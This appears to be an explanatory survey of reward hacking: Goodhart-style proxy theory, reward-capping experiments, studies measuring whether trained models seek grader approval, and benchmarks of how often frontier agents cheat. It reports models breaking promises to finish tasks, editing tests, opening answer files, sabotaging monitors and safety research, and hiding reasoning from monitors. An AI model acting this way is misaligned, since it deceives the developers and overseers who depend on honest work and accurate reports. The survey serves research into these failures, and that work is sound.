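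*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting for high scores can eventually do no better than picking at random if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the score required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected options eventually falls back to the average for all options, because almost every enormous score is due to an enormous error. Selection does worse than random in the example of the nonsense answer, because there the large error always comes with a quality of 0, well below the average of 5. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent and find that this doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails.

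Maximising a faulty proxy does not always harm the goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a grader which adds the same amount to every score still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the highest is safe. The paper also describes cases where optimisation leaves the goal unchanged. In one, automatically revising a prompt raised the score for how well a model's explanations matched the expected ones from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by imitating their wording, but the model identified defects no more precisely than before. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar result for a legal reasoning model rewarded for surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

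### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is safe however hard an agent optimises it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

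J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example of a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen shows that a proxy can sometimes leave things out safely. Suppose each room is truly worth 1 and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. No set of rooms has a higher proxy score but a lower true value than another set. Rounding can be safe too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each of them as 1 never reverses the order. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

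These proxies are safe only because the robot has so few options. If it could also choose at random, the proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom would rank some worse plans above better ones. Cleaning the kitchen for certain has a true value of 1 but a proxy score of 0, while tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic or do nothing has a true value of 0.5 and a proxy score of 0.5.

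Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions partly at random, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial. A trivial reward function gives every policy the same value, so an agent can't learn anything from a trivial proxy. A proxy that ranks every policy as the true reward does is safe, but the designer has to get the whole ranking right.

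The proof is simplest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and then follow one policy throughout. Suppose two non-trivial reward functions never rank two policies in opposite orders. They then share a best policy and a worst policy. Rescale both functions so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Now suppose another policy scores 0.6 on one function and 0.4 on the other. A coin toss between the best and worst policies scores 0.5 on both, so one function ranks the policy above the coin toss and the other ranks it below, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy must therefore have the same score on both functions, so they give the same ranking. This argument doesn't cover the many agents that make a fresh random choice at each step, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for them by a different method.

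Restricting the agent's policies helps only if the restriction is severe. The theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies that come close to the highest proxy score, on the grounds that a good learner will ignore the rest, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. In both cases, the agent can still vary its behaviour slightly in every direction. The theorem no longer applies if the agent has only a finite number of policies, for example because it can never act at random. There is then normally a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward but never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies.

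The original theorem about finite sets of policies required only that two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this. If there are only two policies, any two reward functions that distinguish between them must either agree or give opposite orders, so no safe simplification is possible. The corrected theorem counts how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If each policy's counts are plotted as a point, the points must not all lie on one line. The paper also shows that an agent with a perfect reward function can go wrong in a similar way if its model of the world is imperfect. In this case, a safe imperfect model may not exist even for a finite set of policies. This is a problem for proposals such as Hibbard's, which rely on the agent having an accurate model.

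An agent will not necessarily hack a hackable proxy. The definition counts even disagreements that are tiny or hardly matter. As Skalse and colleagues say, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it does little harm if the dish-washing reward gives that behaviour a low score. They also cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The theorem shows that a designer can rarely rely on the proxy alone for safety, so she also has to consider how hard the agent will optimise it.

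### How far to optimise

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising harder in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its score as the reward. Asking people to judge every optimised answer would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They treated its score, called the gold score, as the truth and trained other reward models on its outputs as proxies.

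One way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, as in the example of the nonsense answer. Another is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when the optimised system gives every answer with the same probability as before, and it grows as the probabilities change. For best-of-n it is

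log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms, which comes to about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's average gold score is set at 0, the gold score under best-of-n follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at d = α/β.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the answers are no better than the starting model's. Beyond that they are worse. These constants are only for easy arithmetic. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using data for at most 1,000 answers, so the larger experiment tested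 its predictions.

For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, R = d(α − β log d), with its own constants. Reinforcement learning also moves much further from the starting model for a given improvement, so the same d represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and smaller declines in those scores. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. Penalising the model for a high KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.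 They warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a proxy. Their gold model also leaves out the error that arises when the answers people choose differ from what they really want.

Later researchers also found overoptimisation in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, when another language model, GPT-4, judges the answers. Correcting for the length of the answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

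More recent work relates how much to optimise a proxy to the amount of feedback used to train it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest gold score a proxy could achieve rises in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. Their theory implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow roughly as log M, because a lower limit wastes some of the feedback and a higher one risks overoptimisation. The formula fits the data closely, but for the smallest proxies log M without the square root fits about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence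 for this exact formula.

A limit on KL divergence may also fail to prevent the damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that it does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors. If a few answers have enormous scores, a model can greatly raise its average score by giving them slightly more often, which hardly changes its overall behaviour.

### Limiting the reward

Capping the reward can also keep an agent from going too far. This works well in the example of the nonsense answer. Suppose every score above 9 counts as 9, and the program picks at random among the answers with the top score. In a batch of 1,000, about 100 good answers reach the cap, along with one nonsense answer on average. The answer picked now has an average quality of about 9.4 instead of 3.7, and the average stays at 9.4 for a batch of 5,000. The cap helps because far more good answers than faulty ones reach it.

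A cap helps much less if cheating is an easier way to reach it. For example, the cleaning robot reached its maximum of 4 points per step sooner by covering the lens than by cleaning.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested a capped reward in a small grid world. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps, and the task reward is close to 1 if it gets there quickly. The agent also has "needs" to explore, pick things up and open doors. These grow over time, and the agent gets a further reward for relieving them, much as a hungry animal might find eating rewarding.

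Each of the agent's three needs lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, which is initially 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls, so it is negative when the drive rises. The rewards over an attempt add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, because the intermediate values cancel. Since the drive can't go below zero, the agent can't get more than 0.75 in total from these rewards. Relieving the same need repeatedly doesn't raise this limit, because the agent loses as much reward while the need grows back as it gains from relieving it again.

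Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents with this action solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second grid world, where the agent must unlock a door and pick up a ball, agents succeeded in none of the 20 runs with the reset and all 20 without it.

An agent could earn more reward by completing the task than by giving it up. An agent that never reaches the goal can get at most 0.75. One that immediately resets its needs, for 0.75, and then takes the shortest route to the goal, typically 17 steps, also earns a task reward of about 0.98. Its total is about 1.7, less a small amount for discounting and for needs that grow back on the way. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each grid world at the settings used in the reset experiments. On every layout, an agent could get at least 1.46 after discounting by resetting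 its needs once or twice and solving the task. The trained agents in the key-and-door world got only about 0.7.

The result is a failure of learning, because the agents didn't find the best policy, which tampers briefly and still solves the task. In Africa and Ting's proof, by contrast, constant tampering is the best policy for the reward the agent receives.

The trained agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and they did not learn to press the reset button and do nothing else. They used the reset on between 6 and 27 per cent of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14 per cent for an agent choosing its actions at random. They picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only about one in six. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting almost at random already uses the reset often enough to collect nearly all of the capped reward, and that the rare reward for reaching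 the goal then competes with frequent rewards for resetting. The study did not test this explanation.

A small charge for each reset restored the task in the one setting where Metoyer tried it.

| Charge per reset | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
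| No reset available | 20 of 20 | – |

Metoyer registered predictions before the training runs, and expected only 3 of 20 to succeed at a charge of 0.1. The needs helped as long as the agent could not reset them. With the task reward alone, 11 of 20 runs succeeded. Adding the needs raised this to 20, and also letting the agent reset them reduced it to 1.

The study is a single-author preprint that tests one learning algorithm in two small grid worlds. Metoyer calculated the returns on the 200 layouts only after finishing the experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. The difference between 2 and 71 successes in 80 is too large to be chance, but other algorithms or settings might not show it. Capping the reward limits how much reward an agent can get from an exploit, but the designer still has to check that the agent learns the task.

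### Language models in grid worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of some older grid-world safety tests. In several of these tests, the agent collects an observed reward while the researchers keep a hidden score of how well it does what the designer wanted.

In one game, a boat is meant to go round a circuit and gets a reward for crossing arrows on the way. GPT-5-mini began moving back and forth between two squares, crossing the same arrow repeatedly. Its average hidden score was 12.66, compared with 48.42 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. GPT-5-mini's loop also collected less of the observed reward than completing laps did (9.43 compared with 24.07), so this example, like Metoyer's, is partly a failure to maximise the proxy.

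The gap between the proxy and the goal is clearer in a game with a dangerous short cut and a supervisor who is sometimes absent. All four models took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini got an observed reward of 28.09 and a hidden score of 13.39.

The prompts gave the models the grid and a list of actions but not the aim of the game, so some of these failures may be misunderstandings. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat game rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without any explanation. A misunderstanding can also look like good behaviour. In a game that tests whether an agent resists interruption, the Thinking model got a high hidden score because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect and walked into it.

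Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) directly on the observed reward. The observed reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes got worse. Their explanation is that the models could already collect some reward when training began, so they settled into the behaviour that earned it before discovering a safer one. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and settings that made behaviour more random did not solve the problem.

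As Metoyer points out, the shortcut in the supervisor game earns more of the reward that training optimises. A better learning algorithm would take it more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward. In the key-and-door world, a better algorithm could solve the task even if resets still carried no penalty.

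## Whether trained AI systems aim at the reward itself

An agent can get a high reward without aiming at it. Metoyer's nearly random agents and Africa and Ting's self-grading models may have done this. Most arguments that an agent will tamper with its reward assume that it chooses actions because of the reward they bring. Researchers disagree about whether training produces such agents.

### Two predictions from one training rule

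Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, so a trained system need not represent reward or want it. His argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a program after each attempt to make successful behaviour more likely and do not use a model of the world to plan.

Suppose a robot can sweep or idle, and a number z in its program sets the probability of sweeping at p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each time the robot sweeps and gets a reward r, the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, replaces z with

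z + αr(1 − p),

where α controls the size of the adjustment. If z is 0, the robot sweeps half the time. With α = 1, a reward of 1 raises z to 0.5 and the probability of sweeping to about 62 per cent. A reward of 2 would raise the probability to about 73 per cent. So the reward determines how much the program changes, but the robot does not have to know about the reward for the rule to work.

The rule also depends only on what the robot has done. If the robot has never covered its camera, the points it would have earned by doing so don't affect its training. Training may therefore never lead to tampering, even if tampering would earn the most points.

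Turner concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

Other researchers, including Joe Carlsmith (2023) and Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), expect capable systems to learn to model their grader and aim at its approval. The grader is the person, program or model that scores a system's output. These researchers' view is consistent with everything in the formula. A language model might train on thousands of coding problems that each need different code, but on nearly all of them it can earn reward by working out what the tests check and then satisfying those tests. If the model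 sometimes reasons this way, the reward strengthens that reasoning too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expect such reasoning to become more common as developers use more reinforcement learning and as models understand their own training better.

The two views predict different responses to information about the grader. If a coding model has only learned separate habits, such as writing tidy code, then learning that its grader prefers something else should make little difference, unless the grader's preference is also evidence of what users want. If the model aims at the grader's approval, the information should change its behaviour, even on tasks that were not in its training, and the effect should grow as training continues.

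### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested these predictions. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Turner's reward optimiser, by contrast, might act from habit without representing a grader at all.

A reward-seeking model is usually hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers intend, because a good grader rewards the intended behaviour. The test therefore has to make the model believe that the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' intentions. Stating this conflict in the prompt is unreliable, since a capable model may suspect a test. GPT-5.5 recognised one such prompt as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

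Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that described what various authorities wanted. They used about 4,600 documents for each preference. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the models could not copy the behaviour.

A first version, with documents about one authority at a time, failed. One model had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading documents in which European law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore gave each copy of a model two sets of documents with opposite messages. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards "comprehensions", a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and users prefer loops. For the other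 copy, the preferences are swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is then

(share of comprehensions in the first copy) − (share of comprehensions in the second copy).

A model that cares only about pleasing users should get a negative number, and one that ignores both authorities should get a number near zero.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it measured a slight preference for the grader in the version trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

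### Broken promises

The main results concern checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and can then complete its coding assignment only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task completed. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

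| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For coding style, Højmark and colleagues compare log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), where R is the rate, because rates near 0 or 100 per cent have little room to move. On this scale, the difference in promise-breaking grows from about 0.75 to about 4.2. The late checkpoint also shows a much larger difference than the early one on a second task, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

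Before it read any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate, so believing that the grader rewards task completion made little difference. Believing that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate a great deal. In this second case, which resembles Turner's pizza test, the late checkpoint usually left its assignment unfinished, although it had read that OpenAI's leadership wanted it done. But some of this drop may have occurred because the documents drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets did so, as the early checkpoint's rate fell well below its starting level under both.

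In one transcript, which the researchers say they cherry-picked, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and fail unfinished work, and decided to make the promise and break it.

The grader's influence on harmless coding style choices also grew during the run, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The gaps in influence between other authorities, such as users and European law, changed little. This makes it less likely that the late checkpoint had simply become better at absorbing documents, which should have widened those gaps too. The grader's influence clearly grew on short Python tasks and the promise task, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma.

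Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both results concern the choice between comprehensions and loops in short Python tasks. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b had probably learned something more general than how to edit tests.

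The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models and mostly from short programming tasks. A negative result would be hard to interpret because the researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable measurements. Training on so many invented documents could also change a model in other ways.

Studies of models' internal activity provide separate evidence that some models represent a grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers counteracted the representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the representation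 played some part in how the model earned its reward.

### Reward as an end or a means

A student who learns that her examiner likes short essays may shorten hers because she loves high marks, or because she needs them to get into university. Her essays get shorter either way, so a reader cannot tell from their length why she wants the marks.

The experiment with opposite documents has the same limitation. A model might treat reward or approval as an end in itself, which Højmark and colleagues call terminal reward-seeking. It might instead seek approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification or gaining influence later, which they call instrumental reward-seeking. Both kinds of model would switch from breaking the promise to keeping it, because new beliefs about what the grader rewards change how to get approval.

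Suppose a model believes that a grader will score its work but that nobody will ever use the score. It should still try to get a high score if it wants approval for its own sake, but it has no reason to if it wants approval only to avoid modification. Testing this would require changing the model's beliefs about the consequences of a score without changing its other beliefs. Even then, the model might pursue a high score out of habit.

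The o3 results therefore count against only part of Turner's position. The late checkpoint had beliefs about a grader and acted on them, which is unlikely if training gave it only separate habits. But the results do not show that it valued reward primarily and for its own sake, which is the claim Turner denied. They are also consistent with his account of training, because reward can strengthen the computation that works out what the grader will reward.

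### When reward hacking spreads

Researchers can also learn what a model has picked up from reward hacking by testing it in situations where it was never trained to hack. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published an early study of this kind in 2024, which *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises as evidence that rewarding simpler forms of gaming can lead to reward tampering.

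In a study reported in November 2025, Anthropic trained a model on documents about reward hacks, then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments from its production training where hacking was possible. Once the model was hacking successfully in more than 2 per cent of attempts, misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what developers intend, increased on all six of the study's evaluations. For comparison, the researchers also ran the training in the same environments while discouraging hacking.

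In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute overview, Rogero (2026) says that the behaviours that increased included deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the problem from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A desire for reward does not explain this pattern very well, because it is unclear what reward a model would expect for sabotaging research. Perhaps the model had learned something broader, such as a disregard for what its developers want.

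The more successful remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The hack still earns the same reward, but the model now has permission to do it, and the bad behaviour spreads less. This fits Turner's account, in which the effect of a reward depends on the computation that came before it. Rogero cautions that researchers do not understand well why the remedy works. In a 2026 follow-up, Jan Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies can hide misalignment, so that it appears only in certain contexts.

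Another follow-up study, *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, reports that a model trained on fairly harmless reward hacks also became more willing to use hacks that required serious harm and evading oversight, though the results may partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested. Phan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qi and colleagues in which agents trained in deliberately vulnerable environments attacked third-party systems in simulations to get higher rewards.

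Models differ in how readily they generalise reward hacking from one problem to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning, and suspect this is because Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise it. When they trained models directly on examples, the GPT-OSS family generalised much more readily. gpt-oss-120b belongs to that family, so the model's jump from 33 to 86 points may not be typical.

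### How often current models cheat

Several times in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions against outside systems while being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said of one case that it had never seen risks around autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world. Researchers have also measured how often models cheat in controlled tests.

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, built a benchmark with ten categories of task. A typical task makes clear that the user expects honest work, but includes a hint about how to cheat. In one, an agent has to work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, and the image's metadata names a file that contains the coordinates. An agent that notices the name counts as cheating only if it tries to read the file. Overall scores ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

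AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. AISI used a language model to review records of cybersecurity tests, in which models attack a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Every model the institute analysed tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

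In December, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes tests of reward hacking. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives further figures for individual models, including 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, based on 25 scenarios.

| Model | CheatBench, September 2026 | Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 |
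|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | between 0.7% and 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

The figures differ partly because the tests count different things as cheating. AISI counts breaches of a task's scope or stated rules, whereas CheatBench also counts breaches of the user's unstated expectations. Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" or telling the agent to do its own work can reduce cheating substantially, although Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work. Rogero reproduces a similar result that the evaluation organisation METR published in 2025. In that test, a model hacked in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, and in 95 per cent when asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

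The opportunities to cheat also differ. CheatBench deliberately includes an accessible way to cheat in most of its tasks, while AISI looked for cheating in tests it had designed to measure hacking skill. Small changes to a task can also greatly affect how much agents cheat. One chess prompt asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to ask agents to demonstrate chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply.

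The method of counting also affects the totals. CheatBench gives its ten categories equal weight, so one high score can noticeably raise a model's overall result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 per cent in mathematical research, where agents can cheat by opening an archive that supposedly contains the proof, but averaged under 6 per cent in the other nine categories. In software engineering, CheatBench counts a task as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt. An agent with an independent 10 per cent chance of cheating in each of five attempts would therefore score about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). The score for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, measures how far a model's probability estimates move towards what the user believes or would like to be true, so it is not a rate of cheating. AISI counts attempts to cheat across whole runs and treats its results as lower bounds,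 because its automated monitor may miss some.

These differences make it hard to tell whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend with capability, while Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they had found an opportunity. Rogero describes mixed results from other studies, including one in which more capable models hacked less overall. AISI suggests that training details, including alignment training, matter as well as capability.

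### What cheating leaves open

A model that cheats may not be aiming at reward. In the photograph task, the agent's stated aim in the prompt is to finish the round with the highest score it can. An agent that opens the file of coordinates might be seeking its grader's approval or following that instruction too literally. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that developers have made models "extremely rabid instruction followers". Researchers could separate these explanations by changing what the agent believes about the grader while keeping the instruction the same.

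Another possibility is that some models misread the rules. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed. This explanation is less convincing for the models in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), because they showed that they knew their behaviour went against users' intentions and disavowed cheating when asked.

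A model that behaves honestly may still be seeking reward, since it has a reason to work honestly if it expects the grader to penalise cheating. We might expect such a model to cheat less when it suspects that a test is measuring its honesty, but Phan and colleagues did not find lower rates of cheating in the episodes where agents expressed this suspicion. This is some evidence that not all the cheating is a search for approval, but it is not strong, because difficult tasks may make agents both more suspicious and more likely to cheat.

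A model's written reasoning can help explain what it is doing, but AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating there. Rogero also warns that if developers use monitors of this reasoning as part of the training signal, models can learn to disguise their reasoning and keep hacking.

A model may clearly state an intention and then act against it. Phan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After a checking tool rejected seven designs, the model found where a colleague's submission was stored. It reasoned that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its own abilities and that it should not look, but it opened the file in its next step. A desire for reward could explain why it opened the file, but not why it had just decided not to.

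## What tampering shows about theories of value

A robot that has edited its program, whatever its aim, may now score 1,000 points per step while its owner has four dirty rooms. Cases like this count more strongly against some maximised quantities than others as accounts of what makes things good, although they can seem to rule out all of them, including pleasure.

### The argument from wireheading

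Let X be whatever quantity someone identifies with value.

1. If value is the amount of X, the outcome with the most X is the best one.
2. Tampering brings about the outcome with the most X.
3. The outcome of tampering is not the best one.
4. Therefore, value is not the amount of X.

The argument is valid, and it is also sound if X is the number in the robot's register. But hardly anyone thought that such a number was good in itself. The owner cared about it only as a sign of clean rooms.

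If X is pleasure, tampering might mean an electrode in the brain. A hedonist rejects premise 3, because she thinks that if the electrode gives someone more pleasure over his whole life than anything else could, that life is the best one for him. A critic may point out that he has no friends, does no work and knows nothing about the world. The hedonist accepts this but holds that such things matter only for the pleasure they bring, so a critic who relies on premise 3 assumes what she denies.

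Premise 3 may still be true, but the critic needs another way to support it. The comparison between P, who wrote her novel, and Q, whose machine replayed the experience, gives some support. But that comparison involves no maximising or tampering, and adding an electrode would not strengthen it. The robot example does not help the critic either. We dismiss the robot's score because we know what the score was for, but the hedonist says that pleasure is not for anything else, and tampering does not show that she is wrong.

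A preference theorist would instead reject premise 2. If the owner wants clean rooms, covering the camera does not satisfy her preference, because it changes only the evidence about the rooms. But Heathwood's 2006 theory counts the belief that one is getting what one wants, even if that belief is false, so Heathwood, like the hedonist, would have to reject premise 3.

Tampering with sensors does not satisfy preferences about the world, but tampering can also change the preferences themselves, as Forrester's operation does by making people want whatever happens. The reply also fails in this case, and premise 2 is true of any theory that adds up satisfied preferences. A defender of such a theory has to reject premise 3 or stop judging lives by the total.

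Objective list theorists face a similar question when people measure the goods on their lists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the psychologist Martin Seligman's suggestion that his field should study positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Suppose a city asks its residents to rate each of these from 0 to 10 and adds up the ratings. A lonely man who changes his rating for relationships from 2 to 10 raises his total by 8 without making a friend. The argument is sound here too, and value is not the total of these ratings. An objective list theorist can agree, because her list includes friendship itself rather than a rating of it.

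However, most lists include pleasure, and an electrode might supply real pleasure. With the weights used earlier, someone with perfect pleasure and nothing else scores 10, far below the surgeon's 37 and the teacher's 34. But if pleasure has no maximum, he scores higher than the surgeon once his pleasure score passes 37. A pluralist who finds this implausible has to limit how much pleasure can contribute, or require some minimum of the other goods.

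### Loss for the designer and loss for the agent

Premise 3 leaves open who the outcome fails to be best for. When the robot edits its program, the owner loses her clean rooms, but the robot may not lose anything. If nothing can be good or bad for a robot, only the owner is worse off. Experiments on reward hacking compare a score with what the designer wanted, not with how well things are going for the agent.

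Human evolution gives a reason to think that gaming a reward proxy need not be bad for the agent who does it. Tomasik (2014) says that pleasure and other rewards are rough guides to what helped animals survive and reproduce. Junk food, video games and sex with contraception supply the reward without the reproductive benefit, and he notes that many human values resemble wireheading in this respect. Natural selection has no intentions, but if we treat reproduction as its objective, a couple who use contraception have gamed the proxy. Few people would conclude that contraception is therefore bad for the couple. Tomasik says that he does not care about spreading his genes for its own sake.

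A hedonist can say the same about the electrode. Pleasure may have evolved because it tracked reproductive success, but that does not make it only a sign of a good life. Even if tampering is not a loss for the agent, though, it need not be a gain.

### Who would enter the experience machine?

In a footnote, Everitt and Hutter compare their agents with people who are offered Nozick's experience machine. They say that a reward-maximising agent would enter it and an agent that maximises a utility function over states of the world would not. The two agents value an action *a* as follows:

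reward maximiser: Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r

utility maximiser: Σ P(s | a) u(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, r is the reward the agent observes, and the sums run over all possibilities. Suppose working has a 90 per cent chance of producing a clean house. A clean house brings a reward of 1 and has a utility of 1, and a dirty house has 0 for both. A machine would show the agent a reward of 1 for certain but leave the house dirty. The reward maximiser values working at 0.9 and entering the machine at 1, so it enters the machine. The utility maximiser values them at 0.9 and 0, so it keeps working.

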